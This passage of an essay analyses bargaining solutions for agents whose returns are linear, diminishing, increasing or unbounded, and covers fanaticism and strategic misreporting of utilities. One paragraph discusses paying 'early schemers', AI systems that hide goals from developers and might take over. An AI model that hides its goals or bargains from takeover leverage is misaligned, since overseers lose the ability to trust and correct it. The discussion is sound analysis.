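Below the satiation level, both agents' utility is linear, so the Nash product is largest at a 50–50 split. The satiable agent therefore gets 50 units, or as many as it can use if that is fewer. With a satiation level of 10, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents 10/11 of their maximum utility, so the satiable agent gets 9.1 units, slightly less than it can use, even though the linear agent gets 90.9.

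Under the relative utilitarian solution, one unit counts as 1/80 for an agent satiated at 80 units and 1/100 for the linear agent, so the satiable agent gets all 80 units it can use and the linear agent gets the remaining 20. If the satiation level is 100, the two agents are identical and all splits tie. But an agent satiated at 99 units gets all 99, because it can use one unit fewer than the linear agent.

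### More to divide

Under the Nash solution, the square-root agent gets a third of the resource however much there is. An agent with utility ln(1 + y) gets a share that shrinks as the total grows.

| Solution | Square-root agent, any total | ln(1 + y), 100 units | ln(1 + y), 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 33.3% | 23.1% | 8.1% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 38.2% | 27.5% | 14.2% |
| Relative utilitarian | 25% | 20.7% | 7.2% |

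The Nash solution balances percentage changes in utility. A 1% increase in the resource raises the square-root agent's utility by about 0.5%, however much it already has. For the logarithmic agent, the same increase adds 0.30% at 23 units but only 0.09% at 81,000 units, so the more it has, the less its percentage changes in utility offset the linear agent's.

The same percentages imply that the linear agent would hold out for longer. Suppose a million units are at stake, the logarithmic agent demands half, and the linear agent offers 8.1%. The logarithmic agent should accept at most a 14% risk that the talks collapse to get half instead, while the linear agent should accept a risk of up to 46% to avoid giving up half. Still, 8.1% of the resource gives the logarithmic agent 82% of the utility it would get from all of it.

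### The mutual worth solution

In these calculations both agents start with nothing. In *Gains from trade* (2013), Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution for parties that already own something. He imagines a galactic republic bargaining with a slug that owns at most one leaf. A rule that gave their preferences equal weight would send a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's output to the slug, so the republic would reject the rule.

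Armstrong's mutual worth bargaining solution sets each party's utility to 0 at the default, where each uses its own resources for itself, and to 1 at the outcome that party would choose if it also controlled the other's decisions. It then maximizes the sum of these utilities. Controlling the slug would gain the republic one leaf, so the sum gives that leaf as much weight as the slug's gain of the whole galaxy. The formula resembles the relative utilitarian one, except that it can leave a party worse off than with no deal.

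Wei Dai, commenting on the post, gave two examples of the rule's results. In the first, Alice and Bob own one unit of resources each. Alice's utility is linear in resources. Bob's rises by 1 per unit up to 1 unit, then by 1/9 per unit up to 1.9 units, and then stops rising. Controlling the other's unit as well would add 1 to Alice's utility but only 0.1 to Bob's, so the rule multiplies Bob's gains by 10. Beyond his first unit, resources then count 10/9 as much for Bob as for Alice, so he ends up with 1.9 units and she keeps 0.1.

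Armstrong accepted the calculation but attributed the result to Bob's low maximum rather than to diminishing returns as such. He replied that if Alice's utility jumped to 2 at 1.05 units, she would get 1.05 units and Bob would get 0.95.

In the second example both agents are linear. Suppose Alice owns 1.01 units and Carol owns 0.99, and they end up with a and c. The rule maximizes

(a − 1.01)/0.99 + (c − 0.99)/1.01

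A unit adds 1.010 to this sum if Alice holds it and 0.990 if Carol does, so Alice gets all 2 units. If Carol had owned 1.01 units and Alice 0.99, Carol would get everything. The Nash solution leaves both with what they own, because no trade of this resource can benefit both.

Another commenter pointed out that Alice would have to turn down free resources. If someone gave Alice 0.10 units and Carol 0.14 before they bargained, their holdings would become 1.11 and 1.13, and the rule would give all 2.24 units to Carol.

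Armstrong's defense is that an agent doesn't know whom it will meet. If it is equally likely to be on either side of a bargain, it should want the rule with the highest total, even if it sometimes loses. He considered allowing only deals that leave nobody worse off, but thought agents would then give up more in gains than they would avoid in losses. Wei Dai answered with the example of an agent that is equally likely to meet someone slightly richer or someone with almost nothing. Under the rule, that agent risks everything it owns for a tiny gain. Armstrong replied that his argument assumed agents know nothing about their future partners. Another commenter thought this unrealistic because most agents have a rough idea of how they compare with others.

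Treutlein replies that the Nash solution also maximizes a weighted sum, and that agents who are unsure whom they will face can apply it to their expected utilities across all possible cases.

The examples also undermine the idea that the rule measures power, because the formula does not distinguish between two reasons for having little to gain from controlling the other agent. The republic would gain little from controlling the slug because it already owns nearly everything, whereas Bob would gain little from controlling Alice because he wants little more than he has.

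### Why diminishing returns help trade

Agents with diminishing returns can both gain by swapping units of one resource if each benefits separately from resources in different places, whereas two agents with linear utility can't. Suppose there are two places with 100 units each, each agent controls one place, and each agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities from the two places.

| Each agent's utility in a place | Each keeps its own 100 units | Both places split 50–50 | Units in a single place worth as much as the split |
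|---|---|---|---|
| y | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| √y | 10 | 14.1 | 200 |
| ln(1 + y) | 4.62 | 7.86 | about 2,600 |

The trade is as good as doubling what they own for the square-root agents, and as good as having 26 times as much for the logarithmic agents. The logarithmic agents gain more because the first few units in the second place are worth much more to them than the last few units in the first.

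Treutlein applies this to his distant agents, who hold one of two sets of values and don't know how common the other set is. The next table gives each side's percentage gain in expected utility under the Nash solution, calculated from his formulas. (The logarithmic percentages need a zero of utility, which he puts at one unit of the resource.)

| Returns to resources | Each expects half of the others to have the other values | Each expects a quarter |
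|---|---|---|
| Square root | 41% | 5% |
| Logarithmic, 100 units | 70% | 17% |
| Logarithmic, a billion units | 93% | 30% |

If each side thinks the other is rarer, it expects less help in return for the help it gives. Square-root agents then also give less, spending only 10% of their resources on the other side's values instead of 50%. Treutlein credits Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease", which makes the gains fall roughly with the square of how common each side thinks the other is. Logarithmic agents still spend 25% on each other's values, so their gains fall more slowly.

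A linear agent can gain from such a trade if the other agent isn't linear. In an example that Treutlein adapts from Armstrong, Alice has 10 units to spend in one place, Bob has 5 in another, and both care about both places. Alice's utility is the total amount spent on her goals. Bob's is the sum of √(2y) over the two places, where y is the amount spent on his goals in each. Under the Nash solution, they each spend 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's. Alice's utility rises from 10 to 11.3. Bob gets 3.7 units instead of 5, but his utility rises from 3.16 to 3.85 because those units are split between two places.

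Uncertainty about the total creates a similar opportunity, as a commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* suggests. Suppose the linear and square-root agents will divide either 50 or 150 units, with equal probability. If the square-root agent receives a third of the total, its expected utility is 5.58. If it instead receives a fixed 32 units, its expected utility rises to 5.66, and the linear agent's expected amount rises from 66.7 to 68 units.

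Linear agents can also gain from goods that they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes people who value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as flourishing people in general, and don't care about simulations of anyone else. If they all agree to spend their resources on flourishing people, each gets a million times as much of what they value. They value this good only a thousandth as much as simulations of themselves, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

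### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that a large enough increase in total resources, which he thinks AI could bring about, would weaken the motive to fight over shares. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if nearly everyone would strongly prefer it to the present. In his model, two parties with logarithmic utility divide a total that is about to grow.

Suppose each party has logarithmic utility and starts with half of the total. If the total grows by 50%, taking half of the new total raises a party's utility by 0.41, and taking 90% raises it by 0.99. If the total grows 1,000 times, the gains are 6.91 and 7.50. If a party that tries for 90% and fails stays where it started, trying is better than accepting half only when the risk of failure is below 59% with 50% growth, or below 8% with 1,000-fold growth. Conflict could also leave both parties worse off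 than they started, which makes trying for 90% even less attractive.

Drexler thinks the logarithm may even overstate the appeal of a larger share. It makes going from $100 million to $200 million a year as valuable as going from $100,000 to $200,000, but most people would care much more about the second increase. He also lists things that growth can't easily supply, such as status relative to others. In his account, power over others remains a problem, and security between unequal parties is a separate question.

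The argument doesn't work for a party with linear utility. With 1,000-fold growth, it should still try for 90% if the risk of failure is below 44%, and further growth hardly changes that threshold. The other party may still do well after a large concession, though. In the earlier example with a million units, the logarithmic agent gave up 92% of the resource and still got most of the utility available to it.

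Proposals to pay misaligned AI systems for cooperating involve the same comparison with the roles reversed. One comment on *making deals with early schemers* (AI systems that hide goals their developers would not want them to have) argues that a tiny fraction of future resources would satisfy AI systems with diminishing or bounded returns. For example, an agent with utility ln(1 + y) would prefer 1,000 units for certain to a 50% chance of a million and otherwise nothing, while a linear agent would want at least 500,000.

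The argument for deals in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* doesn't depend on diminishing returns, because it concentrates on early systems whose chance of taking over is at most about 1%. Even a system with linear utility and a 1% chance of getting everything should accept a guaranteed share slightly above 1%. Redwood Research considers it more important that the system doesn't want people to do things they find deeply abhorrent.

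### Agents that would rather gamble

An agent with increasing returns values each extra unit more than the one before. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and each has utility equal to the square of its amount. An even split gives each a utility of 2,500, while a coin toss for all 100 units gives each an expected utility of 5,000. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both choose the toss. They also choose it if one agent has linear utility, since that agent is indifferent between 50 units and an even chance of 100.

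A square-root agent dislikes the toss, so the Nash solution is a compromise lottery. With 75% probability the square-root agent gets 11.1 units and the other agent gets 88.9. With 25% probability the square-root agent gets all 100. The square-root agent values this lottery as much as 25 units for certain, and the other agent values it as much as 77. These values add up to 102, which is more than the 100 units available.

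*All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives a similar example with two friends, Amicus and Vespasian, who don't know whether they will both have 10 gold pieces or both have 40. Amicus has diminishing returns and Vespasian increasing ones. Vespasian agrees to give Amicus money if they are poor, and Amicus agrees to give Vespasian the same amount if they are rich. If their utilities are the square root and the square of their gold and they transfer 10 pieces, Amicus's expected utility rises from 4.74 to 4.97 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,250.

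Increasing returns can also make an agent reject a compromise that others would accept. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, animal welfare advocates and deep ecologists disagree about wild animals, and a compromise gives each side 60% of what complete victory would be worth. This beats an even chance of winning, which is worth 50%. But if an agent's utility is the square of the fraction of its goals it achieves, achieving 60% of them is worth 0.36, less than the 0.5 it expects from an even chance of winning.

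The essay's extreme case is an agent whose utility doubles with every unit it gains. To get ten more units, it would risk everything for any chance of success above 1 in 1,024. In one story, such an agent controls the whole Earth except for one house, whose owner has a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe. The agent attacks even though its chance of success is 1 in 80 billion, and the bomb goes off.

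A commenter replied that the owner should have offered a lottery with slightly better odds than the attack, provided the agent gives back the world if it loses. The agent would prefer this, but another commenter noted that the loser would have no reason to keep the agreement after the draw. Others thought that agents like this would rarely become powerful, because they would keep gambling until they had lost everything. The author agreed they would be rare but still thought people should prepare for them, partly because opportunities to risk everything for a large gain may not come up often.

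### Equal resources or equal satisfaction

"Equal shares" can mean equal amounts of the resource or equal fractions of each agent's largest possible utility. When the square-root and linear agents divide the resource, the square-root agent gets 50 units under the first meaning and 38.2 under the second. The difference is larger when returns diminish faster and there is more to divide, as when the linear and logarithmic agents divide a million units.

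| Rule | Logarithmic agent's units | Its fraction of attainable utility | Linear agent's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | 500,000 | 95% | 50% |
| Equal fractions of attainable utility (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 141,500 | 86% | 86% |
| Nash | 81,300 | 82% | 92% |

Anyone can check that resources have been divided equally without knowing either agent's utility function. The rule also gives neither agent more for being harder to satisfy. If both have the same claim to the resource, it is hard to see why one should get six times as much because its goals have no natural limit. The rule is efficient as long as both agents still want more. An agent satiated at 10 would waste 40 of its 50 units, but it could give those away without losing any utility.

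One argument for equal satisfaction is that the logarithmic agent loses little. Moving from equal resources to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lowers its utility by 9 percentage points of what it could attain and raises the linear agent's by 36. Someone who didn't know which agent they would be might therefore prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But this argument counts a percentage point of one agent's range as equal to a percentage point of the other's, which a defender of equal resources need not accept. Treutlein gives a similar reason for rejecting the idea that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is fair. He thinks splitting gains equally makes sense only if the agents have a common currency that is worth the same to both.

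He also shows that equal satisfaction gives little weight to how many players share a goal. Suppose three players divide one unit of extra utility, and two of them have exactly the same goals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half of the unit to the shared goals and half to the third player's. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goals, and so would dividing resources equally among the players. If a thousand players share their goals and one doesn't, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives the thousand only half, while the other two rules give them 99.9%.

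## Unbounded, lexicographic and infinite utilities

The linear agent always wants more, but with 100 units to divide, its utility can't exceed 100. The bargaining solutions all rely on some such limit. Nash assumed a bounded feasible set that includes its edge, so that the product of gains has a maximum. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem* (Narahari, 2012) requires a bound only on the agreements that both agents find at least as good as disagreement. The feasible set can therefore include agreements that are arbitrarily bad for one agent, because that agent would never accept them.

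The mildest failure occurs when the gains are bounded but the feasible set doesn't include its upper edge. Suppose the linear and square-root agents will divide a fund that holds 50 units now and closes half of the remaining gap to 100 every year. They don't mind waiting, but they get nothing if they never withdraw the money. Waiting another year always leaves more for both, so no agreement is efficient. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a single-agent example of the same problem, in which acting one step later is always better. After ten years the fund holds 99.95 units, so the agents can withdraw the money then and lose almost nothing.

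### A prize with no upper limit

Unbounded gains cause more serious trouble. Suppose agents A and B bargain over the probability p that A gets a prize worth M to A. Otherwise, B gets a prize worth 1 to B. Their expected utilities are pM and 1 − p, and both get 0 if they don't agree. The table compares this problem with one in which the agents can also choose A's prize and there is no largest prize.

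| Rule | One prize worth M | No largest prize |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | p = 1/2 | the product has no maximum |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | p = 1/2 | every agreement gives A 0% of its largest possible gain |
| Range normalization | all values of p tie | A's gains count as 0 after division by an infinite range, so p = 0 |
| Sum without normalization | p = 1 if M is above 1 | the sum has no maximum |
| Egalitarian | p = 1/(M + 1) | both gains approach 1 but never reach it |

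With a single prize, the Nash solution is p = 1/2 however large M is, as in the earlier medicine example. But if the agents can choose among prizes with no limit on M, the only efficient agreement is p = 0, which gives A nothing. Suppose p is 1/2 and the prize is worth a million to A, so the expected utilities are 500,000 for A and 0.5 for B. If the agents switch to a prize worth 100 million and lower p to 1%, A gets 1 million and B gets 0.99, which is better for both. They can make a similar improvement to any agreement in which p is above 0.

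A very large utility differs from an unlimited one in what A can gain without reducing B's utility. With a single prize, A can gain only through a higher probability p of getting it, which lowers B's utility, and the Nash solution settles that conflict. If there is no largest prize, A can always gain from a larger one instead, and will accept a lower probability in return. B can then keep almost all of its utility by offering A a tiny chance of an enormous prize, so unlimited utility doesn't put A in a strong position.

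Because agents can agree on lotteries, the Nash product has no maximum whenever one agent's gains are unlimited and the other can gain anything at all. Suppose one acceptable agreement gives agent A a gain of g and another gives agent B a gain of b. A coin toss between them gives A at least g/2 and B at least b/2, so the product is at least gb/4, which grows without limit as g does.

### A disagreement that is unlimitedly bad

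The solutions measure each agent's gain relative to the disagreement point, so if an agent would lose a lot from disagreement, every agreement counts as a large gain for it. In the running example, suppose the linear agent has utility −D if talks break down, instead of 0. Its gain from an agreement is then x + D. The table gives the square-root agent's share.

| D | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian |
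|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 38.2 | 25 |
| 50 | 50 | 47.1 | 56.3 |
| 100 | 66.7 | 53.6 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 62.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 85.1 | 100 |

The worse a breakdown would be for the linear agent, the less it gets. When D is 200, even an agreement that gives it no units is a gain of 200. Its first unit raises that gain by only 0.5%, which isn't enough to offset the square-root agent's loss.

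If breakdown is infinitely bad for the linear agent, every agreement gives that agent an infinite gain, so the Nash product can't rank the agreements. One can still take the limit as D grows, where the linear agent gets nothing.

Even this method fails if the breakdown is infinitely bad for both agents. Suppose it costs the linear agent D and the square-root agent E. When D and E are both very large, the agents' shares of the resource raise their gains by only about x/D and √y/E as fractions of those losses. The Nash solution therefore comes close to maximizing

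x + (D/E)√y

The square-root agent gets about 25 units if D is 10 times E, and nearly all 100 if D is 20 times E. Describing both losses as infinite leaves out the ratio D/E, which determines the outcome.

### Infinite expected utility

An agent's expected utility can be infinite even if every possible outcome has finite utility. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ units of utility if the first heads comes on toss n. This has probability 1/2ⁿ, so each of the infinitely many possible values of n adds 1 to the player's expected utility.

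Suppose A's prize is a chance to play this game. The expected utility of that chance is infinite for every positive p, which makes A indifferent between a 1% chance of playing and a 99% chance. B always prefers a lower p, so again no agreement with a positive p is efficient. But this indifference is absurd, because the 99% chance makes A more likely to win any given amount. Expected utility can't express a preference for the 99% chance when it is infinite for both.

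De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, shows that an agent's general beliefs about the world can lead to the same problem as the game, even without a casino that has unlimited funds. The agent gives some probability to every environment a computer program could produce, with a computable minimum for each, such as 1/2ⁱ for program number i. Its utility is a computable, unbounded function of what it perceives. De Blanc proves that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined.

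The proof relies on some programs early in the list producing enormous numbers. As n increases, the largest number that the first n programs produce grows faster than any computable function. The agent's probabilities shrink only at a computable rate, which is too slow to offset this growth. Infinitely many environments therefore offer so much utility that each adds at least 1 to the expected total. If the utility function is also unbounded below, the expected utility is always undefined. The earlier *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that under such beliefs a computable utility function has finite expected values exactly when it is bounded.

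This agent couldn't state a bargaining problem, because disagreement would also have an infinite or undefined value, and its gain from an agreement could be infinity minus infinity. The agent couldn't use expected utility to choose between its options on its own either, so bargaining theory isn't the source of the problem.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that similar agents have a best policy if their utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility. These agents have finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, so a utility function that is continuous over infinite histories must be bounded. The continuity condition therefore also rules out de Blanc's case.

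### Absolute priorities

Some agents have no exchange rate even between their own goals. A hospital might put safety so far ahead of cost that no saving could justify any increase in the risk of a death. Such preferences are called lexicographic because they rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

Lexicographic preferences violate continuity, one of Nash's assumptions about individual preferences. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, continuity requires some lottery between X and Z to be exactly as good as Y. Suppose a hospital ranks avoiding deaths above saving any amount of money, and let X be saving a dollar, Y be no change, and Z be a death. No lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y, because any lottery with a positive chance of Z is worse than Y, and a lottery with no chance of Z is just X, which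 is better than Y.

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if one drops continuity and keeps the other assumptions, an outcome's utility is a list of numbers instead of one number. In the simplest case the list is (a, b). The agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected a and looks at expected b only to break ties. The number N·a + b approximates these preferences when N is large. For any two lotteries, a large enough N ranks them correctly, but no single N works for every pair.

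Suppose A has such preferences and B has ordinary ones, disagreement gives both of them 0, and three deals are available.

| Deal | A's first priority | A's second priority | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 1,000 | 6.5 |

If N is 1,000, the Nash solution is deal 3, because its product is 65,000 and deal 2's is 60,030. Once N is above about 5,970, the solution is deal 2, even if the agents can also agree on lotteries. As N grows further, the ranking depends first on the product of A's first priority and B's utility, which is 60 for deals 1 and 2 and 58.5 for deal 3. A's second priority then breaks the tie in favor of deal 2.

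An agent like this can do very badly on its second priority. Suppose the linear agent's first priority is avoiding a breakdown and its second is getting as many units as possible. Every agreement satisfies the first priority equally well, so the Nash solution depends only on the square-root agent's utility and gives that agent all 100 units, as it does when D is 200 or more.

When both agents have lexicographic preferences, breaking the tie requires an exchange rate between them. Suppose two countries care first about security and second about money. A treaty would raise the first country's security by 2 and the second country's by 1, and it comes with $100 for them to divide. If they receive m₁ and m₂ dollars, the Nash product is

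(2N + m₁)(N + m₂) = 2N² + N(m₁ + 2m₂) + m₁m₂

The first term is the same for every division of the money. When N is large, the second term determines the division, and the second country gets all $100. But we could also measure the first country's security in units ten times as large, so that it gains 0.2 instead of 2. Its preferences are unchanged, since it still puts any gain in security ahead of any amount of money. The second term is now N(m₁ + 0.2m₂), and the first country gets all $100, so the Nash solution is no longer scale invariant.

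An arbitrator could avoid this by applying the Nash formula to the money alone and measuring each country's gain from $0. Each country then gets $50, whatever units are used. However, $0 is only the worst a country could get under the treaty, so the method ignores what would happen if the talks failed.

### Extreme stakes and moral theories

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call a similar worry fanaticism. A theory that someone thinks is almost certainly false can determine what they should do because it attaches enormous value to some option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but knows that about 10 billion billion of them are alive. If she maximizes expected value, the small chance that insects suffer outweighs everything else, and she devotes nearly all her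 time and money to them.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine whether bargaining between the theories would avoid this. They use a version of the Nash solution that raises each theory's gain to the power of the person's credence in that theory. This version is still scale-invariant, so a theory can't dominate merely because its utilities are expressed in large numbers. But it can still dominate if disagreement would be much worse for its rival.

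Suppose Heiyau has 99% credence in a common-sense theory and 1% in a theory that gives priority to insects. Each theory assigns 1 to its preferred option and 0 to the other's. Disagreement is worth 0 under the insect theory and −D under the common-sense theory. If lotteries are allowed, the solution follows the insect theory with probability 1% × (1 + D), up to 100%.

| D | Probability of following the insect theory |
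|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 99 or more | 100% |

The common-sense theory loses influence for the same reason that the linear agent lost its units. By the theory's standards, a breakdown is so much worse than either option that the choice between them hardly changes its total gain.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the Nash solution resists fanaticism somewhat better than maximizing expected value does, but is "not completely immune". The severity of the problem depends on the disagreement point, but theories don't literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks failed. If disagreement gives each theory the worse of the two options, D is 0 and the insect theory gets only the 1% that matches Heiyau's credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also leave open whether fanaticism is always a mistake. Their model assumes bounded utilities,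 so it doesn't cover theories on which value is unlimited.

Kaczmarek and colleagues claim that their bargaining approach avoids the problem. Without an agreement, the insect theory would control only 1% of Heiyau's resources, which limits what it could do alone. It could still have a strong bargaining position if even that much spending on insects would be disastrous according to the common-sense theory.

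### What the repairs change

Theorists have several ways to restore a solution, but most of them change the agent's preferences or beliefs. The agent could then object that the result does not solve the bargaining problem it actually faces.

Truncation removes all options beyond some cap and keeps the agent's ranking of the rest. It is harmless when the cap describes a real limit. For example, Treutlein requires the set of utilities that each of his distant agents can produce to be closed and bounded, which is reasonable if each agent controls finite resources. An invented cap is harder to defend. Any cap on A's prize leads to p = 1/2 under the Nash solution, but both agents would prefer a smaller chance of a sufficiently large prize above the cap. And if an arbitrator caps the linear agent's loss from a breakdown, the square-root agent gets half of the resource with a cap of 50 and all of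 it with a cap of 200.

De Blanc considers bounding the utility function perhaps the simplest approach, and it guarantees that expected utilities are finite. For example, we can replace A's utility u with u/(u + 1,000), which is always below 1. A prize that was worth 1,000 now counts as 0.5, and one worth a million counts as 0.999. There is still no largest prize, but an agreement on the million-point prize with p = 1/2 comes within 0.1% of the product's upper limit.

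The drawback is that bounding A's utility changes its choices. Before, A preferred a 1% chance of the million-point prize to a certain prize of 1,000. Now it prefers the certain prize even to a 50% chance of the million. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any theory that avoids fanaticism is open to a charge of "timidity". For example, if A were certain to get the million-point prize, it would not accept a 99.8% chance of a larger one, however large. Some agents may really have such preferences, and a bounded function describes them correctly. For other agents, someone has to choose the number that sets how quickly returns diminish (1,000 for A), and that choice affects the agent's share in other bargains.

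A third repair keeps the utilities but ignores any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, the St Petersburg game is worth 19, because the chance that the first heads comes on toss 20 is just too small to count. A 50% chance of playing is then worth only 9, not 9.5, because the outcome for toss 19 also falls below the threshold. The agent therefore no longer maximizes expected utility, and the bargaining set may not be convex, since a lottery's value can fall below the average of its prizes. Nor does the threshold help when A's prize has no upper limit. At p = 1/2 the probabilities are far too large to ignore, so A still always wants a larger prize. (De Blanc also suggests that the agent could consider fewer possible environments, which changes its beliefs instead.)

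The remaining option is to keep the agent's preferences and allow utilities to be infinite or infinitesimal numbers. If the St Petersburg game is worth an infinite number H, a 99% chance of playing is worth 0.99H, which is more than the 0.01H that a 1% chance is worth, and the Nash product p(1 − p)H is largest at p = 1/2. If N is infinite, N·a + b exactly represents lexicographic preferences that compare a first and use b to break ties. This approach can handle a single infinite prize, but it doesn't create a largest prize if there isn't one.

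When both agents have something infinite at stake, though, the larger number system requires information that their choices don't provide. If a breakdown lowers both agents' utility by H, then D/E is 1 and the square-root agent gets about 0.25 units. If it lowers the linear agent's utility by 20H instead, the square-root agent gets nearly all 100 units. But the linear agent would make the same choices in both cases, because no number of units would make it accept even a one-in-a-billion risk of a breakdown.

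## Misreporting utilities to gain from the normalization

Every rule described so far takes the agents' utility functions as input. An arbitrator has to ask the agents for these functions or infer them from what the agents say and do, so an agent that knows the rule can adjust its answers.

Without normalization, the simplest lie is about the scale of an agent's utilities. The square-root agent gains by overstating its utilities under the plain utilitarian solution and understating them under the egalitarian solution. Neither lie changes the outcome under a scale-invariant rule. But the outcome still depends on the shape of the utility function, meaning how much each extra unit adds compared with the one before, and an agent can lie about that too. The forum post *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* acknowledges in a footnote that normalization gives agents a reason to lie, and calls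 the problem unavoidable in bargaining.

### Lying about the shape

Suppose the linear agent is honest and the arbitrator can use lotteries. The table shows what the square-root agent gets for four different reports.

| Square-root agent's report | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| √y (honest) | 33.3 | 38.2 | 25 |
| Linear | 50 | 50 | all splits tie |
| Linear up to 99 units, then constant | 50 | 49.7 | 99 |
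| Only 99 units or more are of any use | 50.5% chance of 99 | 50.3% chance of 99 | 99 |

An agent can gain by claiming a linear utility under the Nash solution because that solution balances percentage changes in utility. At 33.3 units, one more unit raises the agent's true utility by 1.5%, but would raise a linear utility by 3%.

The last report succeeds completely under relative utilitarianism, because giving the square-root agent 99 units adds 1 to the sum of utilities and lowers the linear agent's utility by only 0.99. Under the Nash solution, the same report leaves the square-root agent worse off than honesty would. If it has probability p of getting 99 units, the linear agent expects 100 − 99p, and the product p(100 − 99p) is largest when p is 50.5%. The square-root agent dislikes risk, so it values this lottery as much as 25.3 units for certain, which is less than the 33.3 it would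 have got by being honest. This result depends on lotteries. Without them, the Nash solution would give the square-root agent 99 units, because giving it any less would make the reported product zero.

The Nash solution also limits how much an honest agent can lose. When lotteries are available, it gives each agent at least half of its highest reported utility. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez 2003) credits this result to the economist Joel Sobel. The bound holds because the line that touches the frontier at the Nash point meets each agent's axis at twice that agent's gain at the Nash point, and no feasible point lies beyond the line. So whatever the other agent claims, an honest linear agent can expect at least 50 units, and an honest square-root agent gets something at least as good as 25 units for certain. Relative utilitarianism has no such guarantee, and in the last two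 rows of the table it leaves the honest linear agent with one unit.

### Crawford and Varian's theorem

In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) studied strategic reporting by two agents dividing a single good. An arbitrator applies the Nash solution to the utility functions the agents report. These must be concave, meaning that no unit may add more utility than the one before. Crawford and Varian proved that reporting linear utility is then a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. If both agents use it, each gets half the good.

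To see why, suppose an agent reports a concave function u with u(0) = 0. If it has y units, they have added u(y)/y each on average. Since returns never increase, the next unit adds at most that average, so

u′(y)/u(y) ≤ 1/y

The left side is the percentage change that the Nash solution balances against the opponent's. A linear report equals the upper bound of 1/y at every y, so no other permitted report can give the agent a larger share.

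In the running example, this helps only the square-root agent. The linear agent's true utility is already the best report permitted, so it can't gain by misreporting in response.

Gómez sees no reason for a lying agent to claim only diminishing returns. The linear agent could claim a utility of 1 − √(1 − x/100), as if it enjoyed gambling. If the square-root agent is honest, the reported frontier is then a straight line, and the Nash solution is its midpoint, which gives the linear agent 75 and the square-root agent 25.

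Gómez therefore allows such claims, but if the reported feasible set isn't convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything. The agents no longer have a dominant strategy. In the running example, any split that gives the square-root agent between 25 and 50 units can be an equilibrium, in which neither agent gains by changing its report alone. At 25 units the square-root agent does no better than with the coin toss, and at 50 units the linear agent does no better. An agent that can commit to its report first can choose among these splits.

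### Several goods

With one good, everyone knows that both agents want more of it. With several goods, the agents can also lie about which ones they prefer, and no report is dominant. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proves that the game still has some attractive equilibria under a class of solutions that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. Imagine giving each agent half of every good and letting them trade at prices that balance supply and demand. Sobel shows that the result of this trade, calculated from the agents' true utilities, is an equilibrium outcome of the misreporting game. (The exact statement adds that no agent may ask for more of a good than exists.)

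For example, suppose two people divide 12 apples and 12 pears. The first has utility a^(2/3)·p^(1/3) from a apples and p pears, and the second has the reverse preference, a^(1/3)·p^(2/3). If each started with six of each fruit, they would trade one for one until the first had eight apples and four pears and the second had four apples and eight pears.

In the misreporting game, both people can reach this division by claiming to value apples and pears equally. The second person's maximum reported utility is then 24, and the Nash solution gives that person at least half of it, or 12 pieces of fruit. The first person can therefore get at most 12 pieces with any report, and would most like those to be eight apples and four pears. The same reasoning applies to the second person. Many divisions tie under these reports, so Sobel also lets the agents propose how to break ties. The resulting division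 is efficient for their true tastes, even though both misreported them.

Other equilibria may be much worse. In *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, Kıbrıs (2002) warns that manipulation can make the outcome inefficient and extends Sobel's result to more agents and to public goods.

Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, finds the same kind of equilibrium under relative utilitarianism. With a single good, the trade leaves everyone with an equal amount. Competition between satiation claims can also lead to equal division. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and each claims to have linear utility up to some level and no use for more. The agent that claims the lower level gets everything it says it wants, so if one claims 99 units, the other does better by claiming 98. The first then has a reason to claim 97. This undercutting stops at 50,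 where both get what they ask for.

If both agents misreport skillfully, they can end up dividing the resource equally, as if their utilities had not been normalized. If only one of them does, the normalization can leave the honest agent with almost nothing.

### Changing the list of options

An agent can also report its utilities honestly and change the options instead, because even options that nobody will choose can affect the normalization.

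The next table shows how two changes affect the square-root agent when both agents report honestly. Where the solution is a lottery, the entry is the certain amount that the agent values as much as the lottery.

| Change | Relative utilitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
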